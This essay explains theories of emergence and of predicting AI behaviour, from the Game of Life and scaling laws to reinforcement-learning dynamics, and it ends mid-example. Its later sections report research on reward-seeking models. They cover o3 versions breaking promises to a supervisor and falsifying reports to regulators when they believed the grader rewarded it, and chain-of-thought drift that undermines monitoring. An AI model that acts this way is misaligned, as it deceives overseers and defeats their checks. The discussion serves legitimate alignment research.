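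In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau introduced the stricter notion of weak emergence, meaning behaviour that follows from the rules but that only simulation can reveal. A glider on an empty grid barely meets this condition, because someone who has worked through four steps can calculate that it will have moved a million cells down and a million to the right after four million steps. The R-pentomino, another pattern of five live cells, is a much better example. It takes 1,103 steps to settle into 25 separate objects, six of them gliders, and people found this out by running it. Some philosophers therefore treat weak emergence as a matter of degree, measured by how much simulation a fact requires.

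*Strong emergence* is the view that a whole has causal powers of its own that act on its parts (Kim, 2024, *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*). The glider has no such powers, because each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours, whether or not they belong to a glider. The same holds for a neural network on a computer, whose output is computed by arithmetic from the weights, the input and any random numbers. If such a power changed the output, the result would differ from the arithmetic, and engineers would look for a hardware fault. Kim therefore classes the abilities of neural networks as weakly emergent, but uses the term more loosely than Bedau, for anything that the interactions of the parts fully explain.

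Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, use "emergence" as physicists often do. For them, a system shows emergence only if it has a new, shorter description that predicts its behaviour without the details of its parts. Their example is fluid dynamics, which predicts how water flows without tracking molecules. The glider has such a description, "one cell diagonally every four steps", so it is a clear case of emergence for Krakauer and colleagues but a marginal one for Bedau. The R-pentomino's first thousand steps are a clear case for Bedau and a marginal one for Krakauer and colleagues. "Emergent" can therefore mean either that there is a shortcut for predicting a system's behaviour or that there is none.

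### When a derivation from the rules fails

Averages over many parts are often easier to predict than single parts, but deriving them from the rules can still go badly wrong. Suppose that a share p of the cells in a large Game of Life grid is live, and that each cell's state is independent of its neighbours' states. A cell then has exactly three live neighbours with probability 56p³(1 − p)⁵ and exactly two with probability 28p²(1 − p)⁶. It will be live after the next step if it has three live neighbours, or if it has two and is live already, so

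new share = 56p³(1 − p)⁵ + 28p³(1 − p)⁶.

If half the cells are live at the start, applying this formula repeatedly gives a steady share of about 37% live cells. In simulations, the share falls to about 3%. The formula fails because neighbouring cells are not independent. The remaining live cells form small, stable clusters with empty space between them.

*Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (Schmickl, 2022) similarly reports that simple large-scale models of the Game of Life predicted its behaviour well once they were fitted to simulation data, whereas a model that worked upwards from the cells failed. Schmickl takes this as a sign of strong emergence. But the simulations that produced the correct figures used only the cell rules, so the failure shows only that his bottom-up model left out something that matters. In practice, a record of a system's behaviour can support a good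 forecast of an average even when a derivation from the code doesn't.

### Loosemore's argument for experiment

In 2007, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore used the gap between rules and behaviour to argue that his field was using the wrong method. His argument has three steps:

1. In a complex system, it is virtually impossible to derive the regularities of the whole from the rules of the parts.
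2. Intelligence probably involves some complexity of this kind.
3. Researchers should therefore find out by systematic experiment, across many different systems, how low-level mechanisms affect overall performance. They should not expect to deduce the right mechanisms from the behaviour they want.

The first premise generalises from known examples, and it is too strong if it covers every regularity, because some features of a system can be easy to predict even when others are not. The R-pentomino and the glider obey the same rules, but only the R-pentomino needs a long simulation. Rule 146 looks random in detail, but a person can prove that its behaviour has a permanent limit.

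Loosemore supported the second premise by arguing that every serious proposal for an intelligent system, at least once it covers how the system learns, contains parts that depend on one another in ways no solvable equation captures. Present neural networks fit this description well, since the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of a great many others. A simpler reason to expect difficulty is that people who could foresee a planning program's output, such as Deep Blue's moves, would hardly need the program, but Loosemore did not want to rely on this argument.

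Loosemore's conclusion goes further than his premises. Even if intelligence involves complexity, designers may still be able to derive the properties they most need to know, such as that an assistant with no connection to a bank cannot make payments. Loosemore also warned that researchers who kept improving designs that worked on narrow problems might never reach general intelligence and would never see clear evidence of their mistake, which makes the warning hard to test. Developers of language models have since worked largely by experiment, as he recommended. But they have also made great progress by enlarging and adjusting an architecture first used for translation, which is close to the approach he expected to fail.

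### Theory first or prototypes first

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence* objects to using "emergence" as an explanation. He accepts saying that one thing "emerges from" another if a specific model shows how, but argues that the noun usually takes the place of such a model. He writes that someone who has just learned that intelligence is emergent "can make no new predictions." *Is Emergence Magic?*, a critical response, recounts that a reader asked him whether superconductivity was a perfect example of an emergent phenomenon, and he replied that it was, and that non-superconductivity was one too. The response argues that he attacked confused uses of the idea and ignored its best defenders.

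Another response, *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, argues that the word "emergence" conveys information because it means that a property arises from interactions and is absent from the parts. This is fair, and under Bedau's definition the word also means that a forecaster will have to simulate the system. But this information is about how to investigate a metal or a network, and it doesn't make superconductivity any more likely than its absence, which was Yudkowsky's point.

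Yudkowsky has long held that the designers of a very capable AI should understand in advance why it will behave as they intend. If they merely adjust a system until it behaves well, it may do so only under similar conditions. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has hoped instead for general laws of psychology that would help to predict "the behaviors of different classes of intelligent systems", and expects people to learn much of what they need from early, limited prototypes. A theory of minds is hard to develop without any minds to study, but laws found in weak systems may not hold for strong ones. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether people can predict the behaviour of large systems from that of small ones. Researchers can now check this with language models, which developers train at many sizes.

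### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its average error on this task, the *loss*, falls smoothly and predictably as the model and its training grow. In 2022, many practical skills seemed not to follow this pattern. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. Berti and colleagues recount that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

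Even people who knew the full training recipe could misjudge why a model failed at a task. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, succeeded without the changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

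In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose that an answer has L tokens and counts as right only if all of them are. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. For ten tokens this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of right tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
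|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. The model in the first row would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 models many more arithmetic questions, even the small models scored above zero. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the improvement with size looked smooth.

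Multiple-choice tests create jumps in a different way. A model gets the mark for a question once it gives the right option a higher probability than any other, so a rise in that probability from 0.24 to 0.26 can turn a zero into full marks. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under either multiple-choice scoring or scoring that requires an exact match with the right answer.

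They acknowledge that tokens are not really independent. If a model got either every token of an answer right or every token wrong, a 0.8 chance per token would make 80% of answers right, not 11%. Berti and colleagues also question whether counting tokens measures arithmetic. For 4237 + 5487 = 9724, the answer 2724 has only one wrong digit but is 7,000 too low. Someone who uses a model to add up invoices needs the whole answer to be right, so the smooth curve helps them only if they can use it to predict when whole answers will become reliable. Wei and colleagues had already noted that the loss on several such tasks improves before the score does, but that this did not let them predict when the score would rise.

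Some jumps remain even under smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models during training and measured the probability they gave to the right option. That probability, too, began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain value. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. No scoring rule can remove this threshold, but a person can derive it from the architecture before any training.

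### Chance and the arrival of a skill

The dispute of 2022 and 2023 was mostly about curves with one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained the same design many times with different seeds. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, depending on whether the model had learned a method that works for longer numbers. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually over most of the range, even though the most common result jumped from failure to success.

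A made-up example shows how this produces sudden abilities. Suppose that small, medium and large models of one design learn a skill in 20%, 50% and 80% of training runs. A developer who trains one model of each size will first see the skill in the small model with probability 0.2, in the medium one with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and in the large one with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. With probability 0.08, none of the three will learn it. Four developers could follow the same procedure and correctly report four different results. As with the slot-machine program, the share of copies that behave in a certain way is easier to predict than the behaviour of any one copy.

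Training hundreds of large language models is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated this with the public Qwen2.5 models. They randomized the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer, then continued training the whole model, with 80 seeds. The data were news articles mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most of the models with half a billion parameters scored almost nothing because they did not answer in the right format. At 10%, they split into one cluster near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. When exam questions made up more than 20% of the data, all of them scored roughly 25% or more. A model three times as large reached that score in every run with only 10% exam questions.

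The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the exam questions instead of accuracy, so the scoring rule did not create them. The researchers also found true minimum sizes. On the addition task, successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, well before success became usual. It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the largest models, because the Qwen models were small and started with most of their earlier weights, whereas developers train large new models from scratch.

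Krakauer and colleagues consider the debate about curves irrelevant. A program that lacks one loop may fail completely and then work perfectly when someone adds it, but nobody would call that emergence. They distinguish systems of simple, nearly identical parts, such as molecules, from systems that absorb structure from a complex environment. Training sets each weight of a language model individually from an enormous amount of human text, so a new skill may have come from the text and need not reflect new organisation. To establish emergence in their sense, researchers would have to look inside the network and find a few variables that explain the skill without reference to the individual weights.

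Krakauer and colleagues discuss a possible example, OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, but others thought it was more like a large collection of rules of thumb. The evidence that the network used this representation to predict legal moves was also weak. Berti and colleagues describe later, stronger evidence. In models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, researchers found a three-stage mechanism that turns words into abstract variables, continues the pattern in the variables and turns the result back into a word. They did not find robust early stages of this mechanism in GPT-2, which does poorly on such patterns. Detecting a mechanism like this while it was forming would provide a better basis for a forecast than the score alone.

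### Forecasting scores from smaller models

Developers mostly forecast task scores with the method that worked for Schmickl, fitting a simple curve to measurements of the whole system. This can work well under controlled conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests follows a simple power law in training compute when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed. A neural network can also learn to make these forecasts. The one in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with a mean error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard type of curve.

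Predictions have been less reliable outside such conditions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which only a minority of these curves extrapolated reliably. Developers also cannot rely on the loss alone. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers continued training a model in new languages, with or without some English text. The two versions predicted text in the new language almost equally well, but their scores on exam questions differed by up to seven percentage points.

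The hardest case is the one that started the debate, where all the small models score close to zero and there is no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get round this by giving the models help. They may show a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model that has seen the solution influence its choice of each token. With enough help even small models solve some problems. The researchers then fit one formula to all the scores:

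score = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

C is the logarithm (base 10) of the training compute or the number of parameters, and H is the amount of help. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. F is a floor for models that can only guess, L and A are the lower and upper ends of the S-curve, and the β values set its steepness and position. Help and size enter the same sum, so one unit of help has the same effect as raising C by β₂/β₁. If this ratio were 3 and C measured compute, a model with one unit of help would score as well as an unaided model with a thousand times its compute. To forecast a large model's normal score, the researchers enter its size and set H to zero.

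When fitted to models in the Delphi family trained with at most 10^20 operations, the formula predicted the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 percentage points. That model solved 25.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, and a curve fitted only to unaided scores predicted a score 13 points too low. In another family, the curve fitted to unaided scores predicted almost 100% where the true score was 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Across all the reported families and tests, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

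The choice of random seed also affects the Delphi forecasts. Their mean error was 10.2 points with only the original training run at each level of compute, and 3.3 when van Adrichem and colleagues averaged over several runs. The method also needs worked solutions or a suitable stronger model, and they tested it only on questions with checkable answers. They suggest extending it to long tasks, where the first part of a successful attempt could serve as a hint, but have not yet tried this.

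The Delphi result shows that calling an ability emergent, in the sense of Wei and colleagues, can describe a limit of the forecasting method as much as a feature of the models. Researchers could not forecast performance on the school mathematics problems from small models' unaided scores, but they could once the same models had hints. The label is still useful because it warns developers not to take the failure of today's small models as evidence that the next large one will fail. To predict when the skill will arrive, developers need measurements and a fitted curve, and the curve predicts only an average score. A forecast of 25.9% doesn't identify which problems the model will solve, and there is no curve for a skill that nobody has thought to test.

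## What theory can calculate about training in advance

Developers can forecast a large model's average score from small models without knowing why scores rise with size. A theory of training would let them calculate the outcome from the training recipe. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging. They call it *learning mechanics* because it describes how training moves a network's weights, as mechanics describes how forces move objects.

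Simon and colleagues are optimistic about predicting training, mainly because designers choose the whole training recipe and researchers can record every weight at every step. Training is still hard to predict because so many weights affect one another. They cite five kinds of progress: simplified networks that people can solve exactly, calculations for infinitely large networks, simple laws found by measurement, theories of the settings that engineers adjust, and similarities between networks of very different design.

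### An exactly solvable network

The simplest network with two layers multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so its output is abx. Suppose that x is always 1 or −1, that the right output is σx, and that training reduces half the squared error in very small steps. Each weight then changes at a rate equal to the other weight times the remaining error. If both weights start out equal and positive, their product s = ab follows the equation

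ds/dt = 2s(σ − s).

The product grows slowly while it is small, then quickly, and then levels off at σ. If it starts at s₀, it reaches half of σ at time ln(σ/s₀ − 1)/(2σ).

A *deep linear network* has many weights per layer but only multiplies and adds. Under certain assumptions about the inputs and the starting weights, it behaves like a collection of independent pairs of weights, each of which learns one pattern in the data. If each pair's product starts at 0.001, a pattern of strength σ = 3 is half learned at time 1.33, when a pattern of strength 1 has reached only 1.4% of its final value. The weaker pattern is half learned at time 3.45. Starting at 0.0001 moves the two times further apart, to 1.72 and 4.61. Someone who knows the data and the starting weights can therefore predict what the network will learn first, and when.

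Simon and colleagues report that ordinary, nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones. Theorists have solved some nonlinear networks too, but each solution covers only part of how such networks learn, and no single framework yet connects these solutions.

### Scaling laws for loss

The law that developers use most came from measurement. Within one family of architectures, the loss on new data depends in a regular way on the size of the model, the amount of data and the amount of compute. When data and compute are plentiful, the law for size is

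L(N) = E + A/N^α.

N is the number of parameters, here meaning the model's weights. E is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, since no model can predict every next word of a text. Researchers find E, A and α by fitting the formula to trained models.

A tenfold increase in size divides the second term by 10^α and leaves E unchanged. In the made-up example below, E is 1.7 and α is 0.3, so each tenfold increase roughly halves the part of the loss that size can reduce. The last column converts the loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the right tokens.

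| Parameters | Part that size can reduce | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 2.10 | 12.2% |
| 10 billion | 0.20 | 1.90 | 15.0% |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 1.80 | 16.5% |
| 1,000 billion | 0.05 | 1.75 | 17.4% |

A developer who has trained the first three models can predict the loss of the fourth without knowing any of the constants. The loss fell by 0.20 and then by 0.10, so it should next fall by 0.05. Random variation between training runs makes this prediction less exact. If an unlucky seed had given the third model a loss of 1.81, the developer would predict 1.77 instead of 1.75 for the fourth and estimate E as 1.74 instead of 1.70.

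Simon and colleagues concede that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. Some explanations rely on the structure of the data, such as how many dimensions it varies in, but the architecture and the update rule may matter too. No existing theory can reliably calculate the exponent for a realistic network before anyone has trained one. To forecast the loss, developers therefore need results from smaller models of the same family as well as the full training recipe. The law also predicts only the loss, not when a particular skill will arrive.

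### Learning rates that carry over from small networks to large ones

Theory has been more directly useful for choosing the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. If the rate is too low, training takes too long, and if it is too high, the error grows. Trying many rates on a very large model is too expensive, so developers want to find the best rate on a small model and reuse it on the large one.

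A single output unit shows why this fails without a correction. The unit receives n signals, each 1 or −1, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. If its output is wrong by e, one training step with learning rate η changes every weight by ηe in whichever direction reduces the error. All n changes move the output the same way, so the remaining error is

(1 − ηn)e.

With n signals, one step at learning rate η changes the error from e to (1 − ηn)e. A rate of 0.01 therefore removes the error in one step when there are 100 signals, but multiplies it by −99 when there are 10,000. The best rate is 1/n, and the error grows at any rate above 2/n. If the developer writes the rate as η = η₀/n, the remaining error is (1 − η₀)e at every width n. The best η₀ is then 1 for both networks, so the developer can find it on the smaller one.

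Theorists have worked out how the starting weights and learning rate of each layer should change with the network's width. Simon and colleagues explain that every workable choice leads to one of two kinds of training as networks become very wide. In *lazy* training, each weight moves so little that the hidden units compute almost the same thing as at the start, although the many tiny changes together still alter the output. In *rich* training, the hidden units change to represent patterns in the data.

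The scale of a network's output can determine how much its weights change during training. In one experiment, a network with 200 hidden units was trained to imitate a network with three. With the larger network's output multiplied by a small constant, its weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. With a constant 300 times as large, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved.

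The scaling that produces rich training is called the *maximal update parameterization*. Researchers tested it by training transformers of different widths on text from Wikipedia. The best learning rate fell as the networks became wider under the usual scaling, but stayed nearly constant under the new one. However, the proof applies only in the limit of infinite width, and Simon and colleagues say it does not fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

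The learning rate can also be used to predict the *sharpness* of the finished network's loss, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. For the output unit above, the sharpness is n, and training is stable only while n is below 2/η. When researchers train typical networks on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and then stays close to that value. Theorists can explain why it stops there, but they cannot explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks.

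### Replies to sceptics, and what the theory leaves out

The *no-free-lunch theorem* implies that no learning method can generalise well on completely arbitrary data. Sceptics may cite it, but Simon and colleagues argue that real data are far from arbitrary. Many kinds of images and sounds share statistical regularities, and word frequencies follow a similar power law in many languages. This is a fair reply, but it means that a theory must describe the data as well as the network, and they acknowledge that no one has yet found a simple way to describe data.

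They also reject the idea that the number of weights makes theory hopeless. Physicists derived the law relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by imagining infinitely many particles, and it works well for real gases without tracking individual particles. Many theorists similarly believe that practical networks are noisy approximations to infinitely large ones, though nobody has proved this or even stated it precisely. Simon and colleagues say that a general benefit of finite size that cannot be achieved in any other way would refute it.

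The variety of designs may hinder prediction less than it seems to. *Diffusion models* generate pictures by gradually removing noise from a random starting image. When researchers trained diffusion models with quite different architectures on the same task and gave them the same starting noise, the models produced nearly identical pictures. In this case, even a single output can be predicted well from the data and the task, and the architecture matters little. The evidence that different networks also develop similar internal representations is weaker, because it depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

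Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of averages to guarantees about the worst case, so their theory is poorly suited to proving that a system will never cross a limit. They also accept that the theory is too low-level to deal with meaning on its own. It may predict a model's loss, for example, but not whether the model will lie to a customer. For such questions, they look to *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to identify the mechanisms inside trained networks. They hope a theory of training can explain how those mechanisms develop.

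### Which behaviours reinforcement learning strengthens

Developers can also predict the behaviour of a system trained with reinforcement learning (RL) by asking which behaviours will earn more reward. They usually apply RL to a language model after it has learned to predict text. They often reward the model only when a program confirms that its final answer is right, a method called *RL with verifiable rewards*.

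In a simple mathematical version, the policy keeps a score for each behaviour and chooses it with a probability proportional to e^score. One step of the basic method changes each score, on average, by

ηp(r − r̄),

where p is the behaviour's current probability, r is its average reward and r̄ is the average reward of the whole policy. With η = 1, a policy with three behaviours changes as follows:

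| Behaviour | Probability before | Reward | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1 | +0.18 | 38.3% |
| B | 10% | 1 | +0.06 | 11.3% |
| C | 60% | 0 | −0.24 | 50.4% |

Suppose two behaviours, A and B, earn the same reward, but the policy tries A three times as often. A's score then rises three times as much. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls such effects "rich-get-richer dynamics". A useful behaviour that the policy tries one time in a million would gain almost nothing. Predicting the result of RL therefore requires knowing what the model tended to do beforehand as well as what the designers reward.

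*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tests this on small models that play a game. A familiar tool, the key, usually works, but sometimes the evidence favours switching to a hammer. In all six training set-ups, decisions where habit and evidence conflicted moved towards the better choice, even though the model used the key in most of the games it won, which might be expected to strengthen its habit. This fits the formula if one applies it to each situation separately, because where the hammer is the better tool, it earns more than the average for that situation.

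The results also depended on how often the models' initial training text showed a switch to the hammer. When 1 in 23 decisions was a switch, nine out of ten runs that compared small groups of attempts learned to switch, and RL closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When switches were rarer, RL strengthened the old habit and made the model worse.

The formula is much less reliable for a single decision. In one run, the network never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules during RL, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. A network uses the same weights in many situations, so what it learns in one can carry over to others. How often the network had tried the hammer at a particular decision barely predicted whether that decision improved, but whether the network had learned to switch overall in that run mattered much more.

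A theorist can also work out what a reward leaves unconstrained. Many language models write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, two chains that lead to the same answer earn the same reward, even if one is in plain English and the other looks like nonsense. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that this kind of reinforcement learning (RL) permits the language of the working to drift without limit, whereas training on examples of good text does not. In Koller's experiments, the drift appeared when RL taught a kind of reasoning that the original model could not produce. The proof doesn't show what the strange language will look like, or that drift must occur in every run. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward, which is a concern for developers who plan to monitor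 a model by reading its working.

### From simple policies to complex ones

*Singular learning theory* is a mathematical theory of how learners trade accuracy against complexity. In its idealised form, a learner with n pieces of experience favours the solution with the smallest value of

n × error + λ ln n.

The *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures a solution's complexity. It is lower when more nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to RL by replacing error with regret, the gap between a policy's average reward and that of the best policy.

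If a simple policy has a regret of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and a complex one has a regret of 0.02 and a λ of 20, the simple policy has the lower total until 0.08n exceeds 15 ln n, at about n = 1,350. The learner should then switch abruptly to the complex policy. With more policies to choose from, it should pass through several stages, in which regret falls and complexity rises.

The researchers tested this on an agent in a gridworld, a small grid of squares, and found the predicted sudden falls in regret accompanied by rises in λ. They could detect a change of stage even when they estimated λ only from situations where the old and new policies did equally well, so the measurement might reveal a change in how an agent works before its scores do. But the theorem concerns an idealised learner, while this agent learned by ordinary gradient steps. The match is evidence that the theory applies in this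 one small world, but it doesn't prove that the theory applies to large models. Predicting when a switch will happen would also require knowing the regret and complexity of policies that the agent has not yet learned.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

Some researchers want to use theories like these to predict a model's motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a motive simply as a description of a system's behaviour that helps predict its decisions. A motive becomes more common if acting on it causes training to reinforce it, and its final strength also depends on how likely it was at the start.

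*Reward-seeking* is the motive that worries these researchers most. A reward-seeking model tries to work out what will earn reward and does that, whatever its developers intended. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. According to a summary of the framework in *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026), reward strengthens both a motive and the skill of acting on it, and both carry over to other tasks in proportion to how similar those tasks are to the trained one.

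Suppose a developer can run a million training attempts and the model reasons about reward in one attempt out of 1,000. If everything it learns from this carries over between tasks, reward-focused reasoning gets 1,000 attempts' worth of practice, however many tasks there are. A habit that works on only one task gets practice only on that task. Each such habit gets about 10,000 attempts if there are 100 tasks, ten times as many as reward-focused reasoning, but only about 100 if there are 10,000 tasks.

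The two are equal when the number of tasks is one divided by the starting probability of reward-focused reasoning, which here is 1,000 tasks. If that probability falls by a factor of ten, the developer needs ten times as many tasks to reach the same point. This boundary is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and *Physics of RL* reports a nearly straight boundary in its more detailed model.

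The argument depends on how much of the practice carries over. If only a tenth does, the boundary in this example moves from 1,000 tasks to about 10,000. A commenter on the post stresses this assumption and adds that thinking explicitly about reward might help a model discover effective strategies, even if the model is bad at it at first.

A bigger problem is that a sincere intention to do what the user wants works on every task, just as reward-seeking does. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour equally, and notes that some training methods may bring the intended motives close to the same level. Training on varied tasks therefore favours general motives over narrow habits, but it does not determine which general motive the model learns. Reward-seeking has an advantage over the intended motive where the reward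 is flawed, because a reward-seeking model will exploit the flaw and a model with the intended motive will not.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues have since proposed a more general theory in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their *Trait Selection Decomposition* is a mathematical account of why traits of a model become more or less common during RL. It expresses the training pressures on a trait as measurable quantities, so researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. The theory predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers checked the framework on several RL set-ups and models.

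Separating the pressures on a trait is useful because the trait can increase for different reasons. Suppose a coding assistant begins to write longer comments during training. Longer comments may themselves earn more reward, they may be common in attempts that succeed for another reason, or the habit may have carried over from a different task. A developer who wants shorter comments would have to change the reward in the first case, but might need to change the choice of tasks in the last.

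### Measuring reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo 3

Reward-seeking is difficult to observe because a model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that pursues its developers' goals whenever the reward matches those goals. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about their *grader*, the automatic process that scores their outputs, and measured how the models' behaviour changed.

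Two copies of a model each learned from about 9,200 invented articles, memos and similar documents, half about a grader and half about users. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing a piece of code and users preferred another. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The documents described what the grader and users liked but never how AI models behave, so that the models had no example to imitate.

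The result is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate when the grader prefers the feature − rate when the grader opposes it.

If the first copy used the feature in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The parties have to want conflicting things, because in early trials with only one party, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing, and the researchers could not tell whom a model was trying to please.

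They first tried the method on models whose motives they already knew. They trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap favoured the party each copy had been trained to please. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points in a version of the same model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the ordinary model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a much smaller change in another cheating model, which Redwood had already judged less thoroughly trained to cheat.

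The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single RL run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average, while gaps between the other parties changed little. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but needed the tool to complete its task.

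| Stage of the o3 run | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers ran each condition about 300 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two stages. The individual rates are harder to interpret than the gaps. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, probably because they drew its attention to honesty. A second honesty test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

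This is good evidence that the later version gave more weight to the grader, but only on the tasks tested, where the trend varied, and only in one training run. Another seed might have given a different result. The version of o3 that OpenAI released also went through safety training.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model suited to the purpose because its developers published versions from before and after RL with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear, and vigji published the code, documents and outputs so that others can check the work.

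The Olmo result shows that RL with verifiable rewards need not produce a measurable increase in reward-seeking. It does not refute the o3 result, because the two models were trained differently. A supporter of the toy model could say that Olmo's training was not varied enough to cross the boundary. To predict this rather than explain it afterwards, someone would have to estimate before training how likely reward-focused reasoning was at the start and how much carried over between tasks. Neither experiment varied the number of tasks while holding the total amount of training fixed. A developer could test the prediction by training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, with the same total number of attempts and several seeds for each, and measuring the gap.

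## Why identical designs can behave differently in new situations

Training copies of a model with different random seeds shows how much of its behaviour the training recipe determines. In situations like those in the training data, the copies usually behave similarly. In new situations they may not, because training adjusts a model only according to what it does on the training examples. What it does elsewhere also depends on the architecture, the update rule and sometimes the starting weights.

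### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a spam filter checks only whether a message has a link, whether it has an attachment and whether it contains the word "lottery". It can then distinguish 2³ = 8 kinds of message. The filter learns the right labels for six of them and has to guess the other two. Four combinations of labels are possible for those two, and all four fit the six known labels equally well. Averaged over the four combinations, any pair of guesses gets one label out of two right, so a filter that guesses by a sensible rule does no better than one that makes the opposite guesses.

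The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert proved for this type of learning in 1996, generalises the example. All learning methods have the same average score on inputs they have not seen, when the average is taken over every possible way of labelling the inputs.

Simon and colleagues reply that real data are far from arbitrary. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe each message, there are 2 to the power of about a million ways to label the possible messages, and nearly all of them look random. Real mail is more orderly, so a method that favours simple rules can do well on new messages. The theorem therefore doesn't show that learning systems are unpredictable, but it does mean that anyone predicting what a system will do outside its training data needs to know its *inductive bias*, meaning which rules the learner favours.

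### Two filters that agree on all the old mail

Chance can determine which of two rules a smaller filter learns. This filter has one weight for the word "lottery" and one for an unknown sender. It adds the weights that apply and blocks the message if the total is above 0.5. In the training mail, every spam message contains "lottery" and comes from an unknown sender, and no other message has either feature. Training pushes the total towards 1 for spam and 0 for everything else.

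Both features are present in each spam message, so each message changes both weights by the same amount. Training therefore moves the sum of the weights to 1 without changing the difference between them.

| | Starting weights ("lottery", unknown sender) | Weights after training | A job application from an unknown sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | Scores 0.4 and gets through |
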